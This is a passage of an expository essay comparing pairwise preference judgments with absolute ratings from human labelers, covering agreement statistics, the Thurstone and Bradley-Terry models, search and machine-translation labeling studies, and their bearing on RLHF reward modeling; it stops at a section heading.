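# Pairwise preference judgments versus absolute ratings from human labelers: the evidence before 2017 and its link to reward modeling

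## Two ways to ask a person for a judgment

The two main ways to collect human judgments about quality are ratings, in which a labeler gives one item a grade or a number on its own, and pairwise comparisons, in which a labeler picks the better of two items. Companies that test search engines use both, as do researchers who evaluate machine translation and developers who train AI systems on human opinion. Search researchers call the labeler an "assessor", and language researchers use "annotator". Ratings are also called absolute or cardinal judgments, and comparisons are also called pairwise preferences or ordinal judgments.

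Suppose the owner of a search engine wants to know how well it handles the query "soda pop and oral hygiene". In the rating version, a labeler grades one web page as Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect. In the comparison version, the labeler sees two pages side by side and picks the better one. The query and the grades come from *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), an early study that tested the two formats against each other.

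A comparison is strict if the labeler must choose one item and weak if the labeler may declare a tie. Researchers can also infer a preference from two ratings, since a page rated Excellent is presumably better than one rated Fair. This requires no extra labeling, but two pages with the same grade produce a tie that the analyst must decide how to handle.

### Why ratings might be noisy

Whoever designs a rating scale has to decide how many grades it has and what each one means, and Carterette and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how those choices will affect the results. Finer scales also make the labeler's choice harder. One labeler might give a Good to any page that answers the question, while another might require that the answer also come from a dentist.

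Even with careful definitions, labelers differ in calibration, meaning how they map felt quality onto the scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of two reviewers who score papers between 0 and 1. The lenient reviewer never goes below 0.6, and the strict one never goes above 0.4. If each reads a different paper, the lenient reviewer's paper gets the higher score whichever paper is better. Differences in calibration can also be more complicated than a constant offset. One reviewer's 0.2 may correspond to another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 corresponds to the second's 0.9. The machine-learning researcher John Langford tried to correct for calibration by rescaling each reviewer's scores for a large conference in 2012, and found it "significantly harmful".

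Comparisons avoid the problem because they use only the order of a labeler's scores. If a labeler gives an item of true quality x the score f(x), better items get higher scores from that labeler as long as f is increasing. This only helps when the same person judges both items.

Wang and Shah proved that ratings can contain usable information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. Say the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The organizer randomly assigns one paper to each. If the better paper goes to the lenient reviewer, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the better paper has the higher score. If it goes to the strict reviewer, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, and the worse paper has the higher score. But the gap is 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so a rule that picks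 the higher-scored paper more often when the gap is larger will be right slightly more than half the time (about 54% with one of the simple rules the proof allows). Someone who had only each reviewer's ordering could do no better than guess, because each reviewer scored only one paper. Wang and Shah limit their argument to settings such as peer review, where people take time over each score. They concede that in quick online tasks, a labeler's scores may not even match that labeler's own ordering.

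Calibration can also drift within one person over a session. The best data on this come from TREC, a series of search evaluations in which a single labeler normally judges all the documents for a topic. The collections contain many near-duplicate documents, so labelers sometimes unintentionally judged nearly the same text twice. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, counted how often the two judgments differed. Among pairs with at least one document marked relevant, 15% to 24% received different judgments, depending on the collection and the scale. In the largest collection, the rate was 24% with three grades and 19% after the researchers merged the upper two.

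Carelessness alone would produce such errors however far apart the two documents were. In *Relatively Relevant*, however, Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010) found that near-duplicates with conflicting verdicts in one web collection were 455 documents apart on average, compared with 207 for those with matching verdicts. They took this as strong evidence that a labeler's idea of relevance changes as the work goes on. The 2011 analysis found a difference in the same direction in all five groups of collections, but it was statistically significant in only three. Both analyses used ratings, so they don't show how much judgments would have drifted if labelers had compared documents instead.

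Part of the drift may come from what the labeler has just seen. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) showed people the same documents mixed in with different sets of others. People judged the shared documents relevant at a rate of 0.42 when the others were chosen by a method that seeks out relevant documents, and 0.54 when the others were either random or borderline. This fits a 2013 experiment by Scholer's group. As *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) summarizes it, labelers in that experiment graded documents more generously after a run of poor ones.

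A comparison might cancel some of the effect of a judge's mood. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered a judge who is in an unusually generous mood when comparing two samples of handwriting. Both samples look better than they normally would, and the difference between them stays about the same. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a very fine sample makes the other look worse and so exaggerates the difference. He expected contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and stronger for lifted weights or shades of gray.

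### What comparisons cost

A strict comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A choice among five grades can carry up to 2.3 bits, and a score from 0 to 100 more than six. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) describe the resulting objection to comparisons, which is that ratings can already be turned into preferences by sorting them. If people compared two pages by silently rating each one and checking which number was higher, a comparison would be a pair of ratings with most of the detail removed, and asking for it directly could not give better data. The case for comparisons therefore depends on people judging differences in some other way, with less noise than two separate ratings would have. Only experiments can settle whether they do, and the answer may vary by task.

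Comparing items in pairs can also take many more questions than rating them, because n items form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Fifteen web pages need 15 ratings but form 105 pairs, and a hundred pages form 4,950. A researcher can skip many of these pairs by assuming, as sorting algorithms do, that a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If that assumption is wrong, the resulting order may be wrong too. Sorting takes on the order of n log₂ n comparisons, or roughly 60 for fifteen pages and 660 for a hundred, which is still several times the number of ratings.

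### How to measure the difference

Time per judgment is the number of seconds a labeler takes to answer one question. Studies often report the median, because a labeler who takes a break in the middle of a question can distort the average. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, timed reading and deciding separately, since a comparison may be quick to decide but still require the labeler to read two documents. The total time also depends on the number of judgments. Even if a comparison took half as long as a rating, judging all 105 pairs of fifteen pages would take three and a half times as long as rating the fifteen pages.

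Inter-labeler agreement is how often different labelers give the same answer to the same question. Self-consistency is how often one labeler gives the same answer when asked again. The near-duplicates in TREC measure it indirectly. Neither is the same as accuracy, because labelers who share a mistaken idea of what makes a good page can agree with each other and still be wrong.

Raw agreement has a further defect that matters a great deal for ratings and comparisons: two people who answer at random will agree more often when there are fewer answers to choose from. Kappa corrects for this:

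kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two labelers agree on 60% of questions. If they are rating items on a scale with five equally likely grades, they would agree 20% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. If they are comparing pairs with two equally likely answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Agreement of 60% is therefore moderately good for ratings but poor for comparisons. A study that reports only higher raw agreement for comparisons shows very little, because chance agreement is also higher for comparisons.

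The example assumes that labelers use all the answers equally often, which they seldom do with grades. If both labelers call 60% of pages Bad and spread the rest evenly over the other four grades, chance agreement is 40% and kappa falls to 0.33. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* confirms by experiment that a formula that treats categories as equally likely underestimates chance agreement when there are more than two. Kappa also depends on the number of categories and how common each one is, so *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing its values across studies. A cleaner test converts the ratings into inferred preferences and checks whether labelers agree more on those or on direct comparisons, though the result depends on how the analyst treats ties.

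Preferences are transitive when preferring A to B and B to C goes with preferring A to C. This property makes sorting possible. Studies usually report the share of triples of items for which it holds, and that share should be compared with chance. Three strict comparisons among three items can come out in eight ways, and only two are circular, so a labeler who flips coins will produce transitive triples 75% of the time. When one person judges all three pairs, transitivity is a form of self-consistency. In online crowd work, the three answers mostly come from different people, in which case transitivity can only come from agreement among them, as Hui and Berberich note.

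### From comparisons to scores

A pile of answers of the form "A is better than B" is awkward to use, and most applications want a number for each item. Thurstone supplied a way to get one. In his model every item has a fixed position on a scale of quality, but the impression it makes varies from one look to the next, following a normal distribution around that position. The judge prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. Items that lie close together swap places often and items far apart hardly ever, so the proportion of answers that favor A reveals the distance:

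S(A) − S(B) = x · √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r · σ(A) · σ(B))

Here S is an item's position, σ is the spread of its impressions, r is the correlation between the two impressions in a single comparison, and x is the proportion of answers for A, converted to standard deviations of a normal curve. A generous mood raises both impressions together. When impressions rise and fall together, r is positive and the square root shrinks, so the same real difference produces a larger majority. In the simplest version, all items have the same spread and r is zero. The distance between two items is then 1.41 times x, in units of that spread, and a 76% majority corresponds to a distance of 1.

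The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, has the same idea with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out for chess in 1928, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. If s(A) and s(B) are the hidden scores of two items, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

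If two items have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Researchers collect answers and then find the scores that make those answers most probable. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap is very close to 1. If B has the same record against C, A's score in the model is two points above C's, and the model predicts that A would win 88% of the time, even if no labeler ever saw that pair. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually fit the same data in very similar ways. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, call them the two most widely used models of their kind.

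The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same answers as scores of 103 and 102, so an analyst has to fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making all the scores add up to zero. Comparisons can therefore show that one page about soda and teeth is better than another without showing whether either is worth reading, whereas a rating of Bad would show that a page is not.

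The models also require some disagreement. If A wins every time, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. But disagreement can have different causes. Thurstone thought it safe to pool answers from many judges provided the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. If half the labelers want medical authority and the other half want easy reading, the vote between two pages may split evenly and give them equal scores, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

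### Reward models and the two questions

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how good people would judge an output or behavior to be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit such a model to human judgments and then train another system to score well on it. The judgments are mostly comparisons, which developers convert into a reward using the Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone now trains on pairwise data and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

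That design became prominent with a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. By then, researchers in search, translation and crowdsourcing had spent about a decade testing comparisons against ratings, and several had reported that comparisons were quicker and more consistent. Does that advantage hold up after accounting for chance agreement, ties and the large number of pairs? And did the evidence for it influence how people built reward models, or did it only come earlier?

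## Search results: the Microsoft study of 2008

In 2008, Ben Carterette of the University of Massachusetts and three Microsoft researchers ran the first of these tests on web search. They wanted to know whether labelers find it easier to compare pages than to grade them, and they measured ease by agreement and speed. To their knowledge, nobody had compared labelers' performance on the two formats before. Ten years later, the conference where they had presented the study gave it an honorable mention in a Test of Time award.

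### Earlier work on preferences

Carterette and colleagues were not quite the first to compare the formats. Mizzaro's *Relevance* (1997) reviews a series of experiments from the 1960s on how people express judgments of relevance. In one of them, Katter compared rating methods with ranking methods in 1968 and found no reliable method. Experiments from that period also suggested that labelers like scales with many grades but mainly use the two ends. This earlier work predated web search and had not settled the question.

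Research on preferences resumed in 1990, when Rorvig's *The simple scalability of documents* tested whether simple scalability, a theory from mathematical psychology, applied to documents. Under this theory, each document has one position on a scale, and the outcome of a comparison depends only on the two documents' positions. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models make the same assumption. If it holds, preferences are transitive, and the order of two documents doesn't depend on which third document a researcher compares them with. Rorvig found that the theory applied to document abstracts "with some reservations", and proposed building test collections from preferences. Carterette and colleagues report that he considered this imperative, despite the cost, for tasks that aim to find highly relevant documents. They found no follow-up studies that compared preferences with ratings.

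Yao's *Measuring Retrieval Effectiveness Based on User Preference of Documents* proposed scoring a search engine by the distance between its ranking and the user's preference ranking. But researchers who wanted preferences usually inferred them from existing ratings, without testing whether people could supply them directly.

The computer scientist Thorsten Joachims found another source of preferences in the clicks of ordinary users. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), he argued against treating a click as a vote for a page. He cited records from an earlier search engine that had used three ranking methods of clearly different quality. The average position of the links users clicked was almost the same under all three (between 6.0 and 6.3). Users apparently chose the most promising links they saw, however good or bad the whole list was.

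Joachims proposed to treat clicks as comparisons instead. Suppose a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If they read the list from the top, they saw result 2 and skipped it, so result 3 probably looked better. By the same reasoning, result 7 looked better than results 2, 4, 5 and 6. The clicks don't show whether any of these pages is good. His learning algorithm, the ranking SVM, weighs features of a page to violate as few of these preferences as possible. He trained it on 260 queries from about 20 researchers and students, then showed the same group its results mixed with Google's. Users clicked on more of the algorithm's results in 29 queries and more of Google's in 13, with no difference in the other 46.

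In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues checked whether clicks reveal preferences. They tracked students' eye movements while the students answered questions using Google, and five judges separately ranked the search results by how promising they looked. The preferences extracted from clicks matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, and the judges matched each other 89.5% of the time. Clicks were also clearly biased toward the top result. When the researchers secretly swapped Google's first two results, users who clicked on only one of the two chose the upper one 10 times and the lower one 7 times, even in cases where the judges thought the lower one was better.

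The 89.5% covers only pairs on which both judges had a strict preference, and the judges could call two results equal, so it is not directly comparable with the much lower figures in the 2008 study. Joachims and colleagues explained why they asked judges to order results instead of grading them. They wrote that people can make relative decisions more reliably than absolute judgments for many tasks, and cited a textbook from 2000. Search researchers were therefore designing studies around this claim three years before Carterette and colleagues tested it on search results.

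### The experiment

Carterette and colleagues used three formats. In the first, labelers rated pages on five grades from Bad to Perfect. In the second, they chose the better of two pages. The third added two buttons for marking one page as "definitely" better. Neither comparison format allowed ties, because the researchers didn't want labelers to avoid hard decisions.

Measuring agreement required two labelers for every query in every format, and no labeler could see the same query twice, so the study needed six people. All six worked at Microsoft, had a background in search or a related field, and had judged web pages before. Each handled an average of 17 queries per format.

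The 51 queries came from the logs of Microsoft's search engine. Most were vague or ambiguous, such as "binghamton" or "andie mcdowell", and the labelers had to guess what the searcher had wanted. For each query, the researchers took the top five pages from Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, which gave 5 to 15 different pages per query, with an average of 11.9. They saved the pages as images so that slow connections would not affect the timing. In all formats, the same guidelines told labelers to consider the topic, how easy it was to find the relevant part, how much they trusted the site, and whether the page fit the likely purpose of the query.

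Two details of the comparison formats affect the results. First, labelers had a "Bad" button for pages that were irrelevant, broken or spam, and a page marked Bad did not come up again. Second, after the labeler compared two pages, the preferred one stayed on the screen to be compared with the next page in a fixed random order. Once it had been compared with all the others, the process started again with the next two pages. Most comparisons therefore involved a page that the labeler had just looked at.

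The researchers also left in pages with identical content at different addresses, because the address sometimes helped. For example, one query gave a product number that appeared only in a page's address. Labelers therefore had to choose between pages that looked the same, which probably lowered agreement on comparisons. In a follow-up study, the researchers let labelers mark duplicates and reported results consistent with those of the first.

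### Agreement

When one labeler preferred a page, the second labeler preferred it too in 75% to 77% of cases. For comparison, the researchers inferred preferences from absolute ratings and broke ties with a simulated coin flip. Agreement on these inferred preferences was 66% to 67%.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is also higher for comparisons. The study does not report kappa, but it can be calculated from its tables. For comparisons and inferred preferences, the calculation uses three categories: the first page is better, the second is better, or both are Bad.

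| Type of judgment | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five grades | 43% | 24% | 0.24 |
| Preferences inferred from ratings | 64% | 43% | 0.37 |
| Comparisons with "definitely" buttons, ignoring strength | 71% | 43% | 0.49 |
| Strict comparisons | 74% | 44% | 0.55 |

*Calculated from the published agreement tables.*

The overall agreement figures are slightly lower than the ones above because labelers agreed less often that both pages were Bad.

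Strict comparisons have a substantial advantage over inferred preferences, 0.55 to 0.37, and this is a fairer test than setting the 0.55 against the 0.24 for ratings. The 0.24 exaggerates the difference because its calculation counts Good against Excellent as a complete disagreement, just like Bad against Perfect. The two labelers were within one grade of each other on 86% of pages, and the correlation between their grades, again calculated from the published table, was about 0.59.

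Carterette and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, with a χ² of 143 against the usual threshold of 3.84. The 143 seems to be about twice what it should be. The 51 queries, with about 12 pages each, give only some 3,400 pairs, but the table of comparisons has 5,750 entries, so each pair must appear twice, once from each labeler's side. Counting each pair once gives a χ² of about 72. The test also treats the pairs as independent, although the same six people judged them and each page appeared in many pairs. Chance variation among pairs is still unlikely to explain the difference, but six labelers are too few to establish how large the difference would be for other people.

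The treatment of ties is a more serious problem. A labeler who gives two pages the same grade may think they are equally good, but a coin flip replaces that opinion with a random preference. The researchers tested how much this mattered by assuming that labelers would agree on more than half of the ties if they had to break them. Direct comparisons still had significantly higher agreement than inferred preferences when the assumed agreement on ties was no higher than about 70%. Above 80%, inferred preferences had significantly higher agreement.

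A reversal of that kind is unlikely. Pages with the same grade should mostly be close in quality, so people should find them harder to rank than an average pair, on which they agreed only about 75% of the time. The thresholds also allow an estimate of where the advantage came from. Suppose the two formats have equal agreement when labelers agree on 75% of ties, halfway between the thresholds. Raising agreement on ties from 50% to 75% would then raise overall agreement from 64% to 74%, so ties must have affected about 40% of the pairs. For the remaining 60%, agreement on inferred preferences must have been roughly 74%, the same as for direct comparisons of all pairs.

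This suggests that the ratings did badly largely because the five-grade scale produced so many ties. When two labelers each gave a pair of pages different grades, they agreed on the better page about as often as people who compared pages directly. But those pairs were probably easier than average, so people comparing them directly may have agreed more than 74% of the time. Carterette and colleagues did not report that figure separately. They also did not try a finer scale, which would have produced fewer ties but might have made each grade less reliable.

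### How much better

The "definitely" buttons were an attempt to capture some of the detail of a rating in a comparison. Labelers used them in only about 8% of judgments. When one labeler rated a page definitely better, the other labeler did too in 25% of cases for one page of the pair and 13% for the other. Carterette and colleagues concluded that labelers did not apply the option consistently.

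The "definitely" buttons were still somewhat informative. When one labeler used one, the second labeler preferred the same page, with or without a "definitely", 81% to 87% of the time, compared with about 72% after an ordinary preference. But a strong preference from one labeler was a poor predictor of whether the other would also feel strongly. People seem to differ in how large a gap they require before saying "definitely", which is the same calibration problem that ratings have.

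The extra buttons also came with slightly lower agreement on which page was better, as the table shows, and with slower judgments.

### Speed

The median comparison took 2.87 seconds and the median rating 6.33 seconds. Comparisons with "definitely" buttons took 3.15 seconds. All six labelers were faster at comparing. One took three times as long over a rating as over a strict comparison, and another took one and a half times as long.

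Part of this could be an effect of repetition. A labeler rates each page once but sees the same page in many comparisons, and doesn't have to read it again each time. Carterette and colleagues therefore looked only at judgments in which a page appeared for the first time:

| Format | Median, all judgments | Median when a page was new |
|---|---|---|
| Strict comparison | 2.87 s | 3.89 s |
| Comparison with "definitely" buttons | 3.15 s | 5.40 s |
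| Rating | 6.33 s | 6.33 s |

The gap shrinks from 3.5 seconds to 2.4. Because the preferred page stayed on the screen, most of these comparisons required reading only one new page, about as much new reading as a rating. The remaining difference suggests that choosing between two pages is quicker than choosing among five grades. The "definitely" buttons raised the time for a new page to 5.40 seconds, closing most of the gap with ratings, which fits this explanation. Labelers apparently spent time considering how much better a page was, even though they seldom pressed those buttons.

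The experiment provides much weaker evidence about comparisons between two unfamiliar items, because its design produced such pairs mainly at the start of a query. If both pages had been new every time, labelers would have had twice as much to read, and the speed advantage could have vanished. Experienced people could also judge these web pages in a few seconds. With long documents, reading takes up more of the total time, so a faster decision saves proportionally less.

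### Transitivity

Each labeler's preferences were transitive for at least 98% of triplets, and the average was more than 99%, far above the 75% expected from coin flips. Rorvig had also found that preferences for documents were transitive.

The procedure probably made labelers more consistent. With one page fixed on the screen, a labeler could remember its strengths and apply the same standard to each new page. Once a labeler marked a page Bad, it dropped out, so the labeler could no longer make contradictory judgments about it. A labeler might also have stuck with the current winner out of habit. If both labelers saw the pages in the same order, that habit would also have raised agreement between them.

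Even so, the 99% consistency within one person is much higher than the 75% agreement between two people. If most disagreement came from carelessness or passing moods, labelers would have contradicted themselves more often. It seems more likely that they had fairly stable but different ideas of what a good page was. For a query like "binghamton", one person might assume that the searcher wants the city and another that the searcher wants the university, and comparing pages doesn't resolve that difference.

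### The cost of a full ranking

Each comparison took about half as long as a rating, but that does not make up for the larger number of comparisons. The study used at most fifteen pages per query. At the median speeds, rating fifteen pages takes about 95 seconds, while comparing all 105 pairs takes about 301 seconds. With the same total labeling time, three labelers could each have rated every page, and averaging their grades would have reduced both noise and ties. The study did not test whether this would be a better use of the time.

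Because the preferences were so transitive, labelers could sort fifteen pages with about 60 comparisons instead of judging every pair. The "Bad" button reduces the number further. Labelers gave this grade to about 20% of pages in the rating format, and if every other page is assumed to be better than a Bad one, a single click settles all the remaining pairs that include it. Sorting and the button together left about 40 comparisons.

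| Method for 15 pages | Judgments | Time at median speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate every page | 15 | 95 s |
| Compare every pair | 105 | 301 s |
| Sort | about 60 | about 170 s |
| Sort and discard Bad pages | about 40 | about 115 s |

*Times calculated from the published medians. Actual totals would be higher, because medians leave out long pauses.*

Even the fastest of these complete rankings therefore took about 20% longer than the ratings. To take no longer than the ratings, a labeler would have to finish in 33 comparisons, which no sorting method can guarantee. Fifteen pages can be ordered in 1.3 trillion ways, and 33 two-way comparisons can distinguish only 8.6 billion of them. The "Bad" button partly avoids this limit because the order of the Bad pages no longer matters. But marking a page Bad means judging it on its own, so some of the time saved in the comparison format came from a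 simple rating.

Fifteen ratings sort the pages into at most five groups, while the comparisons, which take another 20 seconds per query, rank every page that isn't Bad. Whether the finer ranking is worth the extra time depends on what it will be used for.

Comparisons can require less labeling when the only purpose is to find out which of two search engines is better, as is often the case. Carterette and colleagues scored each engine by the share of pairs it ordered the same way as the labeler. If both engines rank page A above page B, the labeler's preference between A and B changes both scores equally, so there is no need to ask for it. The researchers chose the pairs they expected to change the difference between the engines most, counting any further preferences that would follow by transitivity. They stopped when the trailing engine could not catch up even if every remaining pair went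 in its favor.

This reduced the number of comparisons to about the number of pages. Judging fifteen pages would then take 43 seconds at the median speed, or 58 at the slower speed for new pages. The same approach saved only one or two absolute ratings per query, so rating the pages would still take at least 82 seconds. The resulting judgments are incomplete, however, and Carterette and colleagues noted that someone who also needed them to train a ranking algorithm might not want to stop early.

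A second paper from the same year, Carterette and Bennett's *Evaluation Measures for Preference Judgments*, suggests that an incomplete set of preferences can be enough for evaluation. They took ratings from a TREC collection, with about 906 rated documents for each of 50 topics, and inferred some 142,000 preferences per topic. When they discarded 99.4% of these at random, the ranking of 58 search systems changed little, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the measure. But these preferences came from ratings on three grades, so they contained no contradictions and required no extra work from labelers. The result therefore does not show how well people would supply preferences directly. In listing reasons for interest in preferences, Carterette and Bennett cited the 2008 experiment for its finding on speed and did not mention agreement.

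The extra time needed for comparisons mattered more with larger sets of pages. In *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments*, Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle (2008) had labelers compare 50 web pages for each of 50 topics. Each topic had 1,225 possible pairs, so the researchers assumed transitivity from the start and again kept one page fixed while the others changed. At the speeds in the first experiment, rating 50 pages would take a little over 5 minutes, and sorting them with some 280 comparisons would take more than 13. The researchers wrote that so many judgments "can become quite tiring" and may have made the data noisier. One of the researchers went through the judgments and corrected obvious errors.

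They also used the collection to train two ranking programs, one on the preferences and the other on the same judgments reduced to relevant or not relevant. Among pairs with at least one page in the top ten, the first program put 60.0% in the right order, compared with 58.4% for the second and 48.4% for a random ranking. Both programs learned from judgments that labelers made by comparing pages, so the small difference reflects the detail lost in the reduction and doesn't show whether preferences make better training data than ratings that labelers give directly. The more immediate obstacles were the number of pairs and the need for expert labelers. Later researchers tried to reduce both by choosing pairs more cleverly and hiring crowd workers.

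## Machine translation: the move to ranking in 2007 and the return to ratings

Machine translation researchers had published a comparison of how labelers perform on the two formats a year before Carterette and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study of this kind. The comparison took place at the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, an annual event where research groups translate the same texts with their own systems and help judge the output. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) reported that labelers were faster and more consistent when ranking translations than when rating them. The organizers then used ranking for the official results until 2016 and returned to ratings in 2017.

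### The 2007 evaluation

More than 100 people spent 330 hours on the evaluation and made over 81,000 judgments. They included volunteers, as well as researchers whose systems were competing. Competitors did not judge their own systems. Koehn (2007), one of the organizers, said in the talk *Evaluating Evaluation* that the judges also included students on a machine translation course and paid students in Edinburgh. The texts were parliamentary speeches and newspaper editorials, translated between English and French, German, Spanish or Czech.

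In the rating task, labelers gave each translation two scores from 1 to 5. Adequacy measured how much of the meaning of a human reference translation the machine translation kept, from None to All. Fluency ran from Incomprehensible to Flawless. The instructions did not explain how to quantify meaning, or how many grammatical errors separated one level of fluency from the next. Many labelers at the 2006 workshop had seemed to use the scales to rank the translations, so the organizers decided to ask for rankings directly. In the ranking task, labelers ordered up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed.

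In a third task, software picked out a phrase of up to 15 words in the original sentence and highlighted the matching words in each translation. Labelers ranked only the highlighted parts.

To measure agreement, the organizers drew 40% of the items from a pool that all labelers shared. They also showed each labeler 10% of the items twice. For the rankings, they counted how often two labelers gave the same verdict (better, worse or tied) on a pair of translations.

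| Task | Agreement between labelers | Kappa between labelers | Kappa for self-consistency | Mean time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency rating | 40.0% | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 s for both ratings |
| Adequacy rating | 38.0% | 0.226 | 0.468 | (included above) |
| Sentence ranking | 58.2% | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 s |
| Phrase ranking | 69.3% | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 s |

*The phrase figures for agreement leave out phrases that the systems translated identically.*

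Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that ranking should replace fluency and adequacy scores in future evaluations. But agreement on sentence ranking was still low, with a kappa of 0.373. Koehn told his audience that they should start to worry about any kappa below 0.4.

### Rescoring the ratings as ranks

Differences in strictness between labelers lower the agreement in this table, since a labeler who is a grade stricter than another disagrees on every rating even if both put the translations in the same order. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore rescored the ratings as relative ranks. For each pair of translations, they checked only whether a labeler had given the first one a higher, lower or equal score. These are inferred preferences, as in the search study, but ties count as a third answer. Kappa rose to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy.

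Although the organizers called this increase minimal, it closes more than half of the gap with sentence ranking for adequacy and a quarter of the gap for fluency. The remaining difference is 0.07 to 0.09, at most half the difference in the search study (0.55 against 0.37).

Even that difference may not be due to the format. Each set of rescored ratings covers only adequacy or only fluency, while the ranking task asked for an overall verdict. Two translations with the same adequacy score could still differ in fluency, so adding the two scores would have broken many ties. The organizers did not report agreement on a combined score.

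The estimate of chance agreement is another weak point. The organizers set it at one third for rankings, the lowest possible value, which assumes that labelers chose the first translation, the second translation and a tie equally often. If labelers tied 10% of pairs and split the rest evenly, chance agreement would be 41.5% and the kappa for sentence ranking would fall from 0.373 to 0.29. The rescored ratings probably contained more ties, because five translations had to share five grades. With 40% ties, the kappa for adequacy would be 0.30, almost unchanged, and ranking would lose its advantage. Other plausible tie rates would widen ranking's advantage.

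The two tasks also looked much alike. Both showed up to five translations on one screen, and the ranking form had a row of five buttons beside each translation, from worst to best. Labelers read the same material in both tasks, which helps isolate the effect of the question asked. But they gave their ratings with the competing translations in view, so the experiment provides no evidence about ratings of single items, where differences in calibration and drift over a session could cause more error.

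### What the times measure

The times in the table are averages per translation. The organizers divided the time a labeler spent on a screen by the number of translations on it. (Multiplied by the number of judgments of each kind, the averages add up to 312 hours, close to the 330 that labelers contributed.)

The 26 seconds for ratings covered two scores, or 13 seconds per score, compared with 20 seconds for a rank. The labeler read each translation only once for both scores, so a single overall rating would probably have taken between 13 and 26 seconds. Nobody timed one, so the study cannot show whether ranking or rating is faster when each asks for one judgment.

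Ranking five translations is also a different task from comparing two. At 20 seconds per translation, ranking five took 100 seconds and yielded ten pairwise comparisons, or one every 10 seconds. Rating five took 130 seconds and also yielded ten comparisons, on two qualities, though with more ties. The ten comparisons from a ranking are not independent, however. A labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so a ranking is always transitive and cannot show whether the labeler's preferences are transitive too. Without ties, there are 120 ways to order five translations but 1,024 ways to answer ten separate comparisons.

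Phrase ranking had the best results, but it is the weakest evidence about format because it changed what labelers judged as well as how they judged it. As Koehn explained, the task used phrases because systems make their errors in different parts of a long sentence, which makes whole translations hard to rank. Nobody asked labelers to rate phrases from 1 to 5, so there is no way to tell how much ranking contributed. Kappa was 0.17 higher for ranking phrases than for ranking sentences, a larger difference than the one between ranking and rating whole sentences. The organizers nevertheless dropped phrase ranking after 2008.

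### Two translations at a time

A second paper at the 2007 workshop tested strictly pairwise comparisons. In *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Through Binary System Comparisons*, Vilar, Leusch and colleagues (2007) asked seven bilingual labelers to pick the better of two Spanish translations of an English sentence, or to call them equal. The researchers gave no guidelines on what "better" meant. They used a sorting algorithm to rank five systems with seven matches between systems instead of all ten possible. Each labeler judged 100 sentences per match.

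When two labelers judged the same pair of translations, they fully agreed in 60% of cases, chose opposite winners in 10%, and in the other 30% one declared a tie while the other had a preference. The agreement rate was almost the same as the 58% for ranking five sentences at once. Labelers declared ties in about 27% of all judgments, which makes kappa a little under 0.4 (calculated from the published counts). Showing two translations instead of five did not obviously make people agree more, though this is only a rough check because the languages and labelers differed.

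An earlier evaluation had collected fluency and adequacy ratings for the same systems. When two people judged the same item, about a third of their ratings matched, a third differed by one point, and nearly a third differed by two or more. Vilar and colleagues acknowledged that differences in how labelers use the scale could greatly affect these figures. They did not convert the ratings into preferences, which was the control that made the larger study informative. They guessed that the two methods would take about the same time but did not measure it. *Manual Metrics*, an online survey of the field, credits their method with higher self-consistency as well as higher agreement, although they had tested only agreement.

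Direct comparisons and ratings led to different conclusions about two of the systems. The comparisons were almost evenly split, with 250 wins to 247, but the ratings put one system clearly ahead, with 3.53 against 2.93 for adequacy and 3.31 against 2.46 for fluency. The two evaluations used different sentences, which may explain the conflict. If it does not, one of the formats was misleading, and we could not tell which by checking where labelers agreed more.

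### Nine years of ranking

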